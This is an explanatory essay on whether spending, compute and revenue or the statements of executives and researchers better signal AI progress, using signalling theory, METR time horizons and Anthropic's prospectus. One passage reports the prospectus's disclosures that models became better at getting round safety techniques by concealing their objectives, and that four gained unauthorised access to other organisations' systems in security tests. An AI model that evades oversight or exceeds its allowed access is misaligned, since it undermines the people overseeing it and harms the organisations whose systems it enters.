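# Hard economic indicators versus expert rhetoric as signals of AI progress

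## What an AI progress signal is and what it is checked against

A signal of AI progress is anything an outsider can observe that should change their estimate of what AI systems can do or will soon be able to do. A few companies build the strongest models and keep much of their work private, so investors, governments and the public rely heavily on two kinds of signal. Hard indicators are records of goods made, money spent or received, and people employed, such as chip output, capital spending, revenue and payrolls. Rhetoric, used neutrally here, means public statements, predictions and survey answers. People who follow AI disagree about which deserves more weight, and some doubt that either measures capability, meaning what a system can do when someone tests or uses it.

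In an invented example, the chief executive of an AI company tells an interviewer that systems able to do most office work will arrive within a year. That same week the company signs a fifteen-year lease on a data centre, a building full of the computers that train and run AI models, and it will owe the rent whether or not such systems arrive. The forecast may reflect unreleased models that the executive has seen, or equally a wish to impress investors and recruits. Economists would call it cheap talk, because it is about as easy to make if it is false. The lease is closer to what they call a costly signal, because a company that privately expected demand to collapse would be reluctant to sign it. It is evidence that the company expects demand for computing, but it doesn't prove that a leap in AI is coming, since the company may expect that demand simply because more customers are buying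 the models it already has.

### Capability, deployment and economic effect

"AI progress" can refer to several events that may happen years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, separates three stages. Capability exists once some system can do a task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build that capability into widely used products or workflows. Economic effect begins when AI measurably changes productivity or labour markets. RAND includes this in a broader stage, the onset of societal transformation, which also covers national security and relations between states.

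A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The gap between stages varies in length. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch.

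Cost is one reason a capable system may go unused. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) distinguish what is technically feasible from what is worth a firm's money. The firm pays once to fit a model into its own systems, which outsiders can hardly observe, and then pays again every time the model runs. If either cost falls, deployment can spread without any new capability, so revenue could keep climbing for a year after models stopped improving.

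It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude from productivity figures alone that little is happening. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues found that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly, investment was booming and adoption was rising, but productivity in the sectors most exposed to AI had not departed from its earlier trend relative to other sectors.

Capability is the hardest stage to see from outside. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). Those observations date from 23 September, and METR published them 47 days later, on 9 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI speeds up the company's own research and development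 (R&D), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Hard indicators and rhetoric matter to outsiders largely because of such delays and redactions.

### METR's time horizon

Judging a signal requires a separate measure of AI capability to compare it with. The most watched is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a human *t* minutes, the curve estimates the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*)), where *a* and *b* are the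 fitted values for that model. The horizon is the *t* at which this chance is one half.

A model's horizon describes the difficulty of a task. It does not mean that the model works unattended for that long or can do every job of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the tasks where results were mixed.

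The readings have climbed fast. METR added GPT-5 in August 2025 and put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December. It added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, after correcting its analysis in early March, put that model at about 12 hours. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded that July, gives the doubling time as seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. By then, METR was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

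A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. It becomes saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show which is stronger. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. As a test nears saturation, the analyst's small decisions start to affect the results. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

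Benchmarks can also be unreliable for other reasons. SWE-bench Verified was a standard coding benchmark for years, but it lost that status in February 2026, when OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The research group Epoch AI describes this in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Scores on such a benchmark could rise because models remember the solutions, or stay flat because correct solutions are marked wrong.

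These problems affect the level of the time-horizon trend more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

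So the slope is safer to quote, but a steady doubling time can still hide quite uneven gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks (timed by how long humans take) are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

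METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported fast gains that are getting harder to measure. The gains were weaker on work that required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays two examples from MIT Technology Review: METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

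### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Remote Labor Index

Combining many tests reduces dependence on any single one. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks across many subjects into one number. Wiblin, who would choose it over any other single figure, describes progress as roughly constant from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the index at the latest reading.

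The index's main weakness is that a point on it doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work, so it is decent evidence that one model is better than another but poor evidence of how much more anyone could do with the better model. It is also easy to read too much into short stretches of the index. On Anthropic's internal version, Claude Mythos Preview brought about six months' progress in three months, and then the pace fell back to its old rate over the next two. In July, Wiblin took this as a sign that the jump came from training an unusually large model, but warned that two data points could not settle the question. METR's later estimate points the other way. It puts the pace of capabilities progress since October 2025 at about twice that of the previous 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI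 in 2027*).

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to paid work. It gives AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks with software tools) real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

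That is a very large change in 13 months, and it was sudden partly because the index counts only projects that fully meet the professional standard. An agent whose work improves from hopeless to nearly acceptable gains no points, but a modest further improvement can then bring many projects up to the standard at once. The score for a given month also depends heavily on the model chosen, as the gap between 41% and 21% shows.

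Unlike much employment, a freelance project also starts with a brief and ends with a delivery. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met its standard for an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extends this argument with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. Naam extrapolated the METR trend to 1 September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the Epoch index and METR never measured it. The direction is still believable, because METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much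 worse when people grade the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

The yardsticks are still useful for catching large errors. They all show that capability has risen steeply since 2024, so a signal that pointed to stagnation over those two years was wrong. They are much less useful for determining whether a signal was off by a factor of two.

### Timing and strength

A leading indicator moves before the thing of interest, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Data-centre construction leads demand for computing, as Soto and colleagues point out, because builders finish the structure before anyone fills it with servers. Measured productivity lags, historically by years. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what it is checked against. Capital spending comes before the computing capacity it buys, but it may come after the unreleased model that prompted the spending.

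An early signal can still be weak. The standard measure of a signal's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds, so evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nothing. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and evidence with a ratio of 3 raises those to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

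The numbers in this version of the opening case are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the chance of a large capability jump within a year starts at 20%.

| What the outsider observes | Probability if the jump is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive forecasts the jump | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 24% |
| Company signs the contract | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 43% |
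| Executive makes no such forecast | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 8% |
| Company signs no contract | 40% | 80% | 0.50 | 11% |

The forecast barely changes the estimate, because this executive would probably have made it anyway. The lower half of the table shows that when someone who nearly always predicts a breakthrough doesn't predict one, the missing forecast is stronger evidence against a jump than the missing contract is. A habitual optimist's forecasts are therefore weak evidence, but the person is still worth listening to.

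If the forecast and the contract were independent, seeing both would raise the chance to about 49%. They seldom are, because an executive who has just committed the company to fifteen years of rent will talk up AI whatever happens next. Once the outsider knows about the contract, the forecast adds almost no information.

Much of the argument over hard indicators depends on the 20% in the contract's row, the chance that a company would sign even if no jump were coming. That figure might be 50% in an investment boom, when rivals are all signing. The likelihood ratio would then drop to 1.2, and the contract would raise the estimate only to 23%, slightly less than the executive's forecast did.

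## The case for trusting money and hardware over words

People who trust hard indicators over rhetoric argue that a company loses money on a mistaken lease but not on a mistaken forecast. They add that chips are physically tied to capability in a way forecasts are not, because developers need chips to train and run models. Sarma and colleagues make both points in their RAND report and describe capital investment as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game".

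Unlike a company's spending on chips, stated opinions also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a survey question can shift researchers' forecasts for human-level AI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

Economists have worked out when spending is informative and how much information talk can convey. Their conditions are stricter than the phrase "skin in the game" suggests.

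### When spending is informative

Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. Every applicant claims to be able, so the claim doesn't help employers choose. They can still use education to tell applicants apart if less able people find it harder to get.

In a simple version, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Each unit of education takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay for an able worker and 1 for a less able worker. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y* raises anyone's pay by 1. That raise outweighs the effort for an able worker if *y* is less than 2, but for a less able worker only if *y* is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, even though the education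 in this model teaches them nothing useful.

The sorting depends entirely on the difference in cost, so even a very expensive signal is worthless if it costs everyone the same. If a unit of education cost everyone 0.5, any requirement worth meeting for able workers would be worth meeting for the others too. Employers would see the same qualification on every application and learn nothing from it. Economists call this outcome pooling. When the two groups behave differently, they call it separation.

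The same reasoning applies to an executive who is raising money. Suppose, with invented figures, that investors cannot tell two companies apart. The strong company has unreleased results that point to much better models, and the weak company has none. Either company would gain $10 billion if investors took it for the strong one, because it could then raise capital more cheaply. Both can sign contracts for computing that they must pay for even if they don't use it. The strong company expects to find paying uses for nearly all of it and to lose only 10% of the contract's value by committing early, while the weak company expects to lose half.

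A $15 billion contract would cost the weak company $7.5 billion, less than the $10 billion it gains by bluffing, so both companies would sign and investors would learn nothing. Above $20 billion, the weak company would lose more by bluffing than it gains, but the strong company would still sign anything up to $100 billion. A contract between those two figures therefore identifies the strong company. An interview could not do that, because the weak company can express optimism as easily as the strong one.

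A computing contract is a better signal of AI progress when a company bluffing about its models would lose much more on it than an honest one would. Outsiders usually see the contract's size, not this difference in losses. A right to cancel shrinks the difference. A shortage of computing also shrinks it, because a company with disappointing models can then rent its spare capacity to a rival at little loss. A huge contract signed in a boom may therefore be less informative than a smaller one signed when nobody else wanted the chips.

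### How much information survives in talk

Investors can learn something from an executive's statements even when the executive has committed no money to back them. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled a speaker who faces no penalty for what they say and a listener who can't check it. They showed that some information can still get through, but less as the two sides' interests move apart.

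In the standard example, an executive knows how good the company's prospects are on a scale from 0 to 1, where every value is equally likely. Investors want to match their investment to the true value, but the executive wants them to invest as if it were higher by a fixed amount, *b*. If investors believed the executive's number, the executive would add *b* to it. If investors expected this and subtracted *b*, the executive would add still more, so investors can't believe any exact number.

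A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the executive says only whether prospects are below or above 0.3. Investors act on the midpoint of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". An executive whose prospects are 0.3 would like investors to act on 0.4, and both midpoints miss that by 0.25. Executives with better prospects prefer 0.65 and those with worse prospects prefer 0.15, so none of them gains by lying.

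At most *N* ranges can work this way, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.01, the executive can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. The maximum falls to two when *b* is 0.1 and to one when *b* is 0.25 or more, so in that last case investors learn nothing.

Someone trying to close a funding round has a large *b*, so listeners should trust the details of their claims least. A statement that AI is improving quickly might still be informative, but a prediction that it will match human researchers by a particular spring probably isn't. In the example, the optimistic message covers 70% of the possibilities and the pessimistic one only 30%, so an admission of poor prospects is more specific.

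The discount does not apply equally to everyone. An academic with no shares in AI companies has a smaller *b* than a chief executive in the middle of a funding round, and the chief executive's *b* may be smaller a month after the money arrives. The model also assumes a single conversation with no penalty for lying. Executives have reputations to protect and can be sued by investors, so their statements may be more informative than the model implies.

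### RAND's ratings of the signals

RAND's April 2026 report rates six signals people use to judge when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. "Compute" below means computing power, and "scaling laws" are the regular relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data that go into it.

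| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational, with bubbles or underinvestment |
| General shift towards earlier AGI dates | High | Definitions vary, and the people asked are a biased sample |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Methods, training or benchmarks may change |
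| Specific timeline predictions | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

Compute and capital are at the top of the ratings and dated predictions are near the bottom, which supports trusting money and hardware as consistent and independent signals. However, Sarma and colleagues state that the ratings do not measure predictive accuracy for specific timelines. Spending could rise steadily for a decade, and so count as a very consistent signal, without indicating whether AGI is five years away or thirty.

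The general shift towards earlier dates is also rated "High", though it consists mostly of rhetoric, drawn from expert surveys, prediction markets and the outputs of forecasting models. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasts of economic growth and employment are rated "Low", although they are about money. Observed trends are therefore rated above specific forecasts, which is not quite the same as rating money above words.

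Crawford and Sobel's result also suggests that the direction of expert opinion is more reliable than the dates experts give, but for different reasons. Sarma and colleagues discount specific dates because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI and because small changes in assumptions shift the predicted date a lot. Both problems would remain even if every forecaster were perfectly honest.

The "High" rating for capital investment is harder to accept, since independence is half of what the ratings cover. Sarma and colleagues point out elsewhere in the report that the companies investing most are often the ones making the boldest claims about timing. Their forecasts and spending reinforce each other, so they cannot count as independent confirmation. The report also synthesises published work, and AI models drafted most of its prose under human direction and checking, so the ratings are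 best read as the team's considered judgement rather than as measurements.

The rating for compute is better justified. The amount used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, and this affects what developers can build regardless of what anyone believes. Linking compute to capability still requires other evidence, such as scaling laws, which are rated only "Medium". A forecast of AGI's arrival based on chip counts also depends on that weaker evidence.

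### Is revenue harder to game than benchmarks?

Revenue might avoid some of these problems, because it comes from customers rather than the company's own plans. The claim that revenue is harder to game than benchmarks came up in a discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their model predicts when AI will automate coding and then AI research, mainly by extending METR's time-horizon trend.

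Kokotajlo wrote in the post that extrapolating AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy was also a decent way to predict when AGI would arrive, though he trusted it less than the model. A commenter asked why he trusted it less. The commenter said revenue seemed better to extrapolate than benchmarks or computing power because it is "much less gameable" and has a clearer threshold for AGI, namely revenue about as large as world output.

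Lifland replied that such extrapolations were useful but provided much less evidence than the model. Extending OpenAI's revenue gives a different answer from extending Nvidia's. Growth at start-ups also usually slows as they get bigger, and Lifland saw no good way to predict when it would slow at AI companies without thinking about capabilities, which the extrapolation was supposed to avoid. Kokotajlo basically agreed, but thought the gap between the two methods was not huge and favoured a weighted mix. Neither forecaster adopted the commenter's claim about gaming, but they objected mostly to the extrapolation, which leaves open whether that claim was right.

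The commenter has a good case on that narrower point. Sarma and colleagues describe two episodes that show how easily a company can compromise a benchmark. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. OpenAI's access makes o3's score harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the solutions. In the other episode, Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and entered it in LM Arena, a public leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

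Neither company had to persuade a customer to pay for anything. To earn revenue, a company has to do that month after month, and customers have every reason to stop paying if the product disappoints. In Spence's terms, their payments are a costly signal of how useful today's models are. They are much weaker evidence about next year's models, which customers have not seen.

Revenue also has no ceiling that current models are close to reaching. Kokotajlo worried in the post that METR would have practically given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and to test on people. METR's warning in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable suggests his worry was reasonable. Accountants can measure a company's revenue in much the same way even after it grows a hundredfold. Kokotajlo also said in advance that revenue growth of fourfold or more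 in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones. Committing to such thresholds makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome figure later.

Companies can still inflate their revenue by selling below cost or through circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer who then buys from it. These methods cost more than tuning a model for a leaderboard, so revenue seems harder to game than leaderboard scores.

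Real payments can mislead someone who doesn't ask where the money came from. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a spokesperson for a pyramid scheme who tells people to ignore theory and look at the record, in which everyone who invested got back 144% of their money two years later. The payments to early investors are real, but they come from later investors and will stop when recruitment does. AI companies differ in that they sell something people use, but the parable still applies to anyone who treats a run of payments as evidence that needs no theory.

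### Belief and other people's money

A large investment is evidence of what the investor expects, but it is evidence of what AI will be able to do only if the investor is well informed. Sarma and colleagues argue that the scale of spending sets the present boom apart from earlier ones. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade, whereas the largest technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure by 2025. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it sets one research project against the construction budgets of several giant companies. Even a fair comparison would show only that today's investors are more committed than their predecessors, and they could still be wrong.

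The investor's confidence may also be lower than it looks. Sarma and colleagues note that a company may spend because it would be catastrophic to fall behind a rival that built transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on a very large scale. If missing out would cost the company $1 trillion, and spending $50 billion now would prevent that loss but bring no other benefit, the spending is worthwhile whenever the chance of such AI is above 5%. An outsider who inferred from the $50 billion that the company thought transformative AI was likely could overestimate its confidence by a factor of ten or more. Sarma and colleagues add that the biggest spenders have few other investments that look as attractive, in which case some of the money would go into AI even on modest expectations.

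Spence's condition is also harder to meet when somebody else bears the loss. In the invented example, only the strong company would sign a $50 billion contract, because the weak one expected to lose $25 billion by signing. If lenders would absorb 80% of any loss, the weak company's expected loss falls to $5 billion, less than the $10 billion it gains by bluffing, so it signs too. To deter it, the contract would have to exceed $100 billion, five times the earlier threshold.

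A young company with little to lose is an even harder case. If it has only $5 billion and can go bankrupt, it can lose at most $5 billion, however large the contract, so no contract would deter it from bluffing for a gain of $10 billion. Announcing a contract ten times as large would get more press coverage, but investors would learn nothing more from it about the company's models.

Lenders to an AI company risk their own money, so the interest rate they demand is informative too. But they generally know less about unreleased models than the company does, and inside knowledge is the main reason to watch the company's spending. Spending from a company's own profits is better evidence than spending with borrowed money, though the managers who approve it are still mostly risking their shareholders' money. An executive's decision to keep nearly all of their shares in the company when they could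 easily sell them, or to buy more, would be stronger evidence.

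## The case for listening to researchers and executives

A company bases its decisions about how much computing power to buy partly on what its researchers report about the next model. An outsider who treats the resulting contract as evidence is therefore relying on those researchers' judgement, but receives it months later and mixed with other motives, such as fear of a rival. People who favour listening to insiders would rather hear that judgement directly.

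Researchers at AI companies have evidence that the public lacks. While a model trains, they watch its training curve, a plot of its errors over time, and can see whether it is improving as fast as they expected. They use finished models before the public does. They also know about failed training runs, which companies have little reason to publish.

Anthropic's own publications show how long such knowledge can stay private. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August AI agents were working about six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff could see this as it happened, but outsiders read about it on 16 October. Ten days later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Its full accounts ran only to the end of June.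 Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this was because the company had not had time to prepare later ones.

Private knowledge helps outsiders only if insiders report it honestly. Spence's condition applies to words as well as contracts, so a statement is credible if anyone who didn't believe it would lose too much by making it.

### Sacrifices and statements against interest

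Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind the AI Futures model, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. OpenAI could then have cancelled his equity, which by his account made up about 85% of his family's net worth. It later dropped the threat and let him keep the equity, but he did not know it would when he refused. Someone who privately thought OpenAI was handling AI well would have had little reason to take that risk. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though not that his forecasts are accurate.

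Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He gave up less than Kokotajlo risked, since he was 75 and could have retired anyway. His warnings are persuasive mainly because they go against his own interest by casting doubt on the value of his life's work.

More recently, an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the leading AI companies are "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. The researcher gave up a job at a company about to sell shares, and the colleague, who stayed, still took some risk by saying this about their employer during the sale.

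Companies can make sacrifices too. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes without restriction, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The refusal makes it less likely that Anthropic's warnings about AI are pure publicity, but it is poor evidence of how capable the next model will be.

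A company's call for restraint can look more harmful to its business than it is. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a blog post in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in AI development. They wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic was growing fast and preparing to go public, and a pause would hurt it, so the post seems to go against the company's interest.

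However, a warning that a product may soon be able to improve itself also advertises the product. A Miami Herald article pointed out that Anthropic expanded its most powerful model a day after filing to go public, and concluded that its safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar". Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. A company risks very little by calling for a pause that takes effect only if every rival agrees, so the call is weaker evidence of sincere concern than what Kokotajlo did.

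### Anthropic's prospectus and its executives' interviews

Legal liability can also discourage exaggeration. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in its prospectus, generally without proving that it meant to deceive them. Suing over an optimistic interview is much harder, so if executives exaggerate in interviews, the prospectus is probably more restrained.

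Three interview claims make a fair comparison. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) a forecast about AI training its own successor. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* collects statements by chief executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Nolan reports Amodei's estimate of the odds that AI will destroy humanity. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) has the longest extracts from the prospectus.

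| Subject | Executives in public | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| AI improving AI | Clark: over 60% chance that an AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | Models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform research |
| Scale of change | Amodei: AI better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years, if the exponential trend continues | AI will rapidly change every sector, with more impact than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet |
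| Danger | Amodei: 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

The prospectus's claims about how much AI will change are as ambitious as those in the interviews, but they include no probabilities or dates. Even the June post's figure of 80% of code becomes "a large and growing share". This is roughly consistent with Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a speaker with an interest in the outcome can credibly convey a broad range but not an exact figure. The missing numbers are only weak evidence that the executives doubt their own forecasts, because careful lawyers would probably remove a dated prediction whether or not the client believed it.

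Liability doesn't make every sentence in a prospectus equally reliable. A company is much more likely to be sued over a risk it left out than over one it overstated, so extra warnings carry little legal risk. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes, but anyone who had followed its public statements could have predicted the warning. Semafor had even written a spoof risk factor about the collapse of civilisation before the filing. Optimistic passages are protected differently. Anthropic introduces the one about industrialisation with "We believe", and courts are lenient about opinions that a company sincerely holds.

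Statements of present fact are more useful, because a company takes a legal risk if it knowingly makes false ones. Anthropic states that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also reports that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that four of them gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each of these admissions is evidence of capability as well as danger.

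The passages about AI improving AI mix fact with hope. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for a future stage in which agents can build and train models themselves. If Anthropic had known in October that this work was going badly, the filing would have exposed it to lawsuits, so the passage is decent evidence that its leaders still thought the plan could work, though not that they knew it would. Anthropic also warns that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" protective measures.

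Mowshowitz objects that the existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks Anthropic is playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. The wording in ABC News' extract fits that view, since "concerns have been raised" doesn't attribute the concerns to anyone. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is much more informative about what he thinks, even though he faces less liability for giving it.

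### What Anthropic's staff expect

A survey of a company's whole workforce should be less of a sales pitch than a forecast from one of its executives. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and a sample of US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030. Among respondents, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then.

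The two polls differed in method, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees in August and did not weight the results. In the same month, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the analysis left those answers out. Counting them as not expecting a discovery would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

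Staff who didn't respond matter more. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so only about a quarter took part. Even on the deliberately harsh assumption that everyone else at the company held the same views as the public, the true figure for staff would be about 52%, still more optimistic than the public.

Inside knowledge is one explanation for the remaining gap. Staff have more experience of AI doing their work. For tasks that suit AI, 59% of staff said it cut the time they needed to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. More than half of staff thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. Sacher and colleagues also found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher unemployment,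 and by a similar amount. The groups therefore seem to reason similarly about jobs and to differ mainly in what they have seen AI do and what they expect it to do.

But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. If staff were optimistic because they had used much stronger unreleased models, they should also have rated current AI more highly, unless they thought the question was about public products. Their private knowledge is more likely to be about how fast AI is improving. Some of it may also not apply well to other fields, because software is a large part of Anthropic's work and coding is among the things AI does best. A fourfold speedup in a programmer's work, for example, is weaker evidence about AI's prospects in experimental biology than about its prospects in software.

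Selection probably explains much of the gap. Nolan notes that many employees joined for Anthropic's safety mission, which appeals most to people who already expect very powerful AI. They would have given optimistic answers on their first day, before seeing any internal results.

Motivated belief is harder to measure. Employees who own shares benefit if AI succeeds, and the poll took place less than three months before the prospectus appeared. Comparing researchers who see training curves with accountants who don't would help to separate inside knowledge from the other explanations. Both groups may own shares and both chose to join, so inside knowledge would be a more likely cause if the researchers were much more optimistic.

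The survey's economic results are a reason for caution about both groups. When Sacher and colleagues put the answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median staff member's answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median US adult's implied 5.4%. Even the lower figure is about double America's usual rate. Either the public also expects an extraordinary boom, or the model turns moderate answers about time saved into implausibly large effects. The staff's reports of time they have already saved are better evidence than their forecasts, though people can also misjudge how much time they have saved.

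### Changes of opinion

Morning Consult repeated the public survey in September, and the proportion expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%. Repeating the staff poll would be even more useful, because selection and share ownership shift slowly, so a sudden change in the staff's answers would more likely reflect something they had seen.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. If an executive always names a date four years too early, a move from 2034 to 2029 still represents a five-year change of belief, because both dates are off by the same amount. 80,000 Hours reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI "as soon as 10 years" away in autumn 2024 and "probably 3–5 years away" by January 2025. His date came forward by at least four years in a few months. In June 2026 he thought it was "only a few years" off, which suggests his date had hardly moved in 17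 months.

An insider's change of mind is most valuable when no public event explains it. Hassabis may have been reacting to public news, since OpenAI had published striking results from its o3 reasoning model in December 2024. His change of mind might therefore have told outsiders little they could not have found out themselves.

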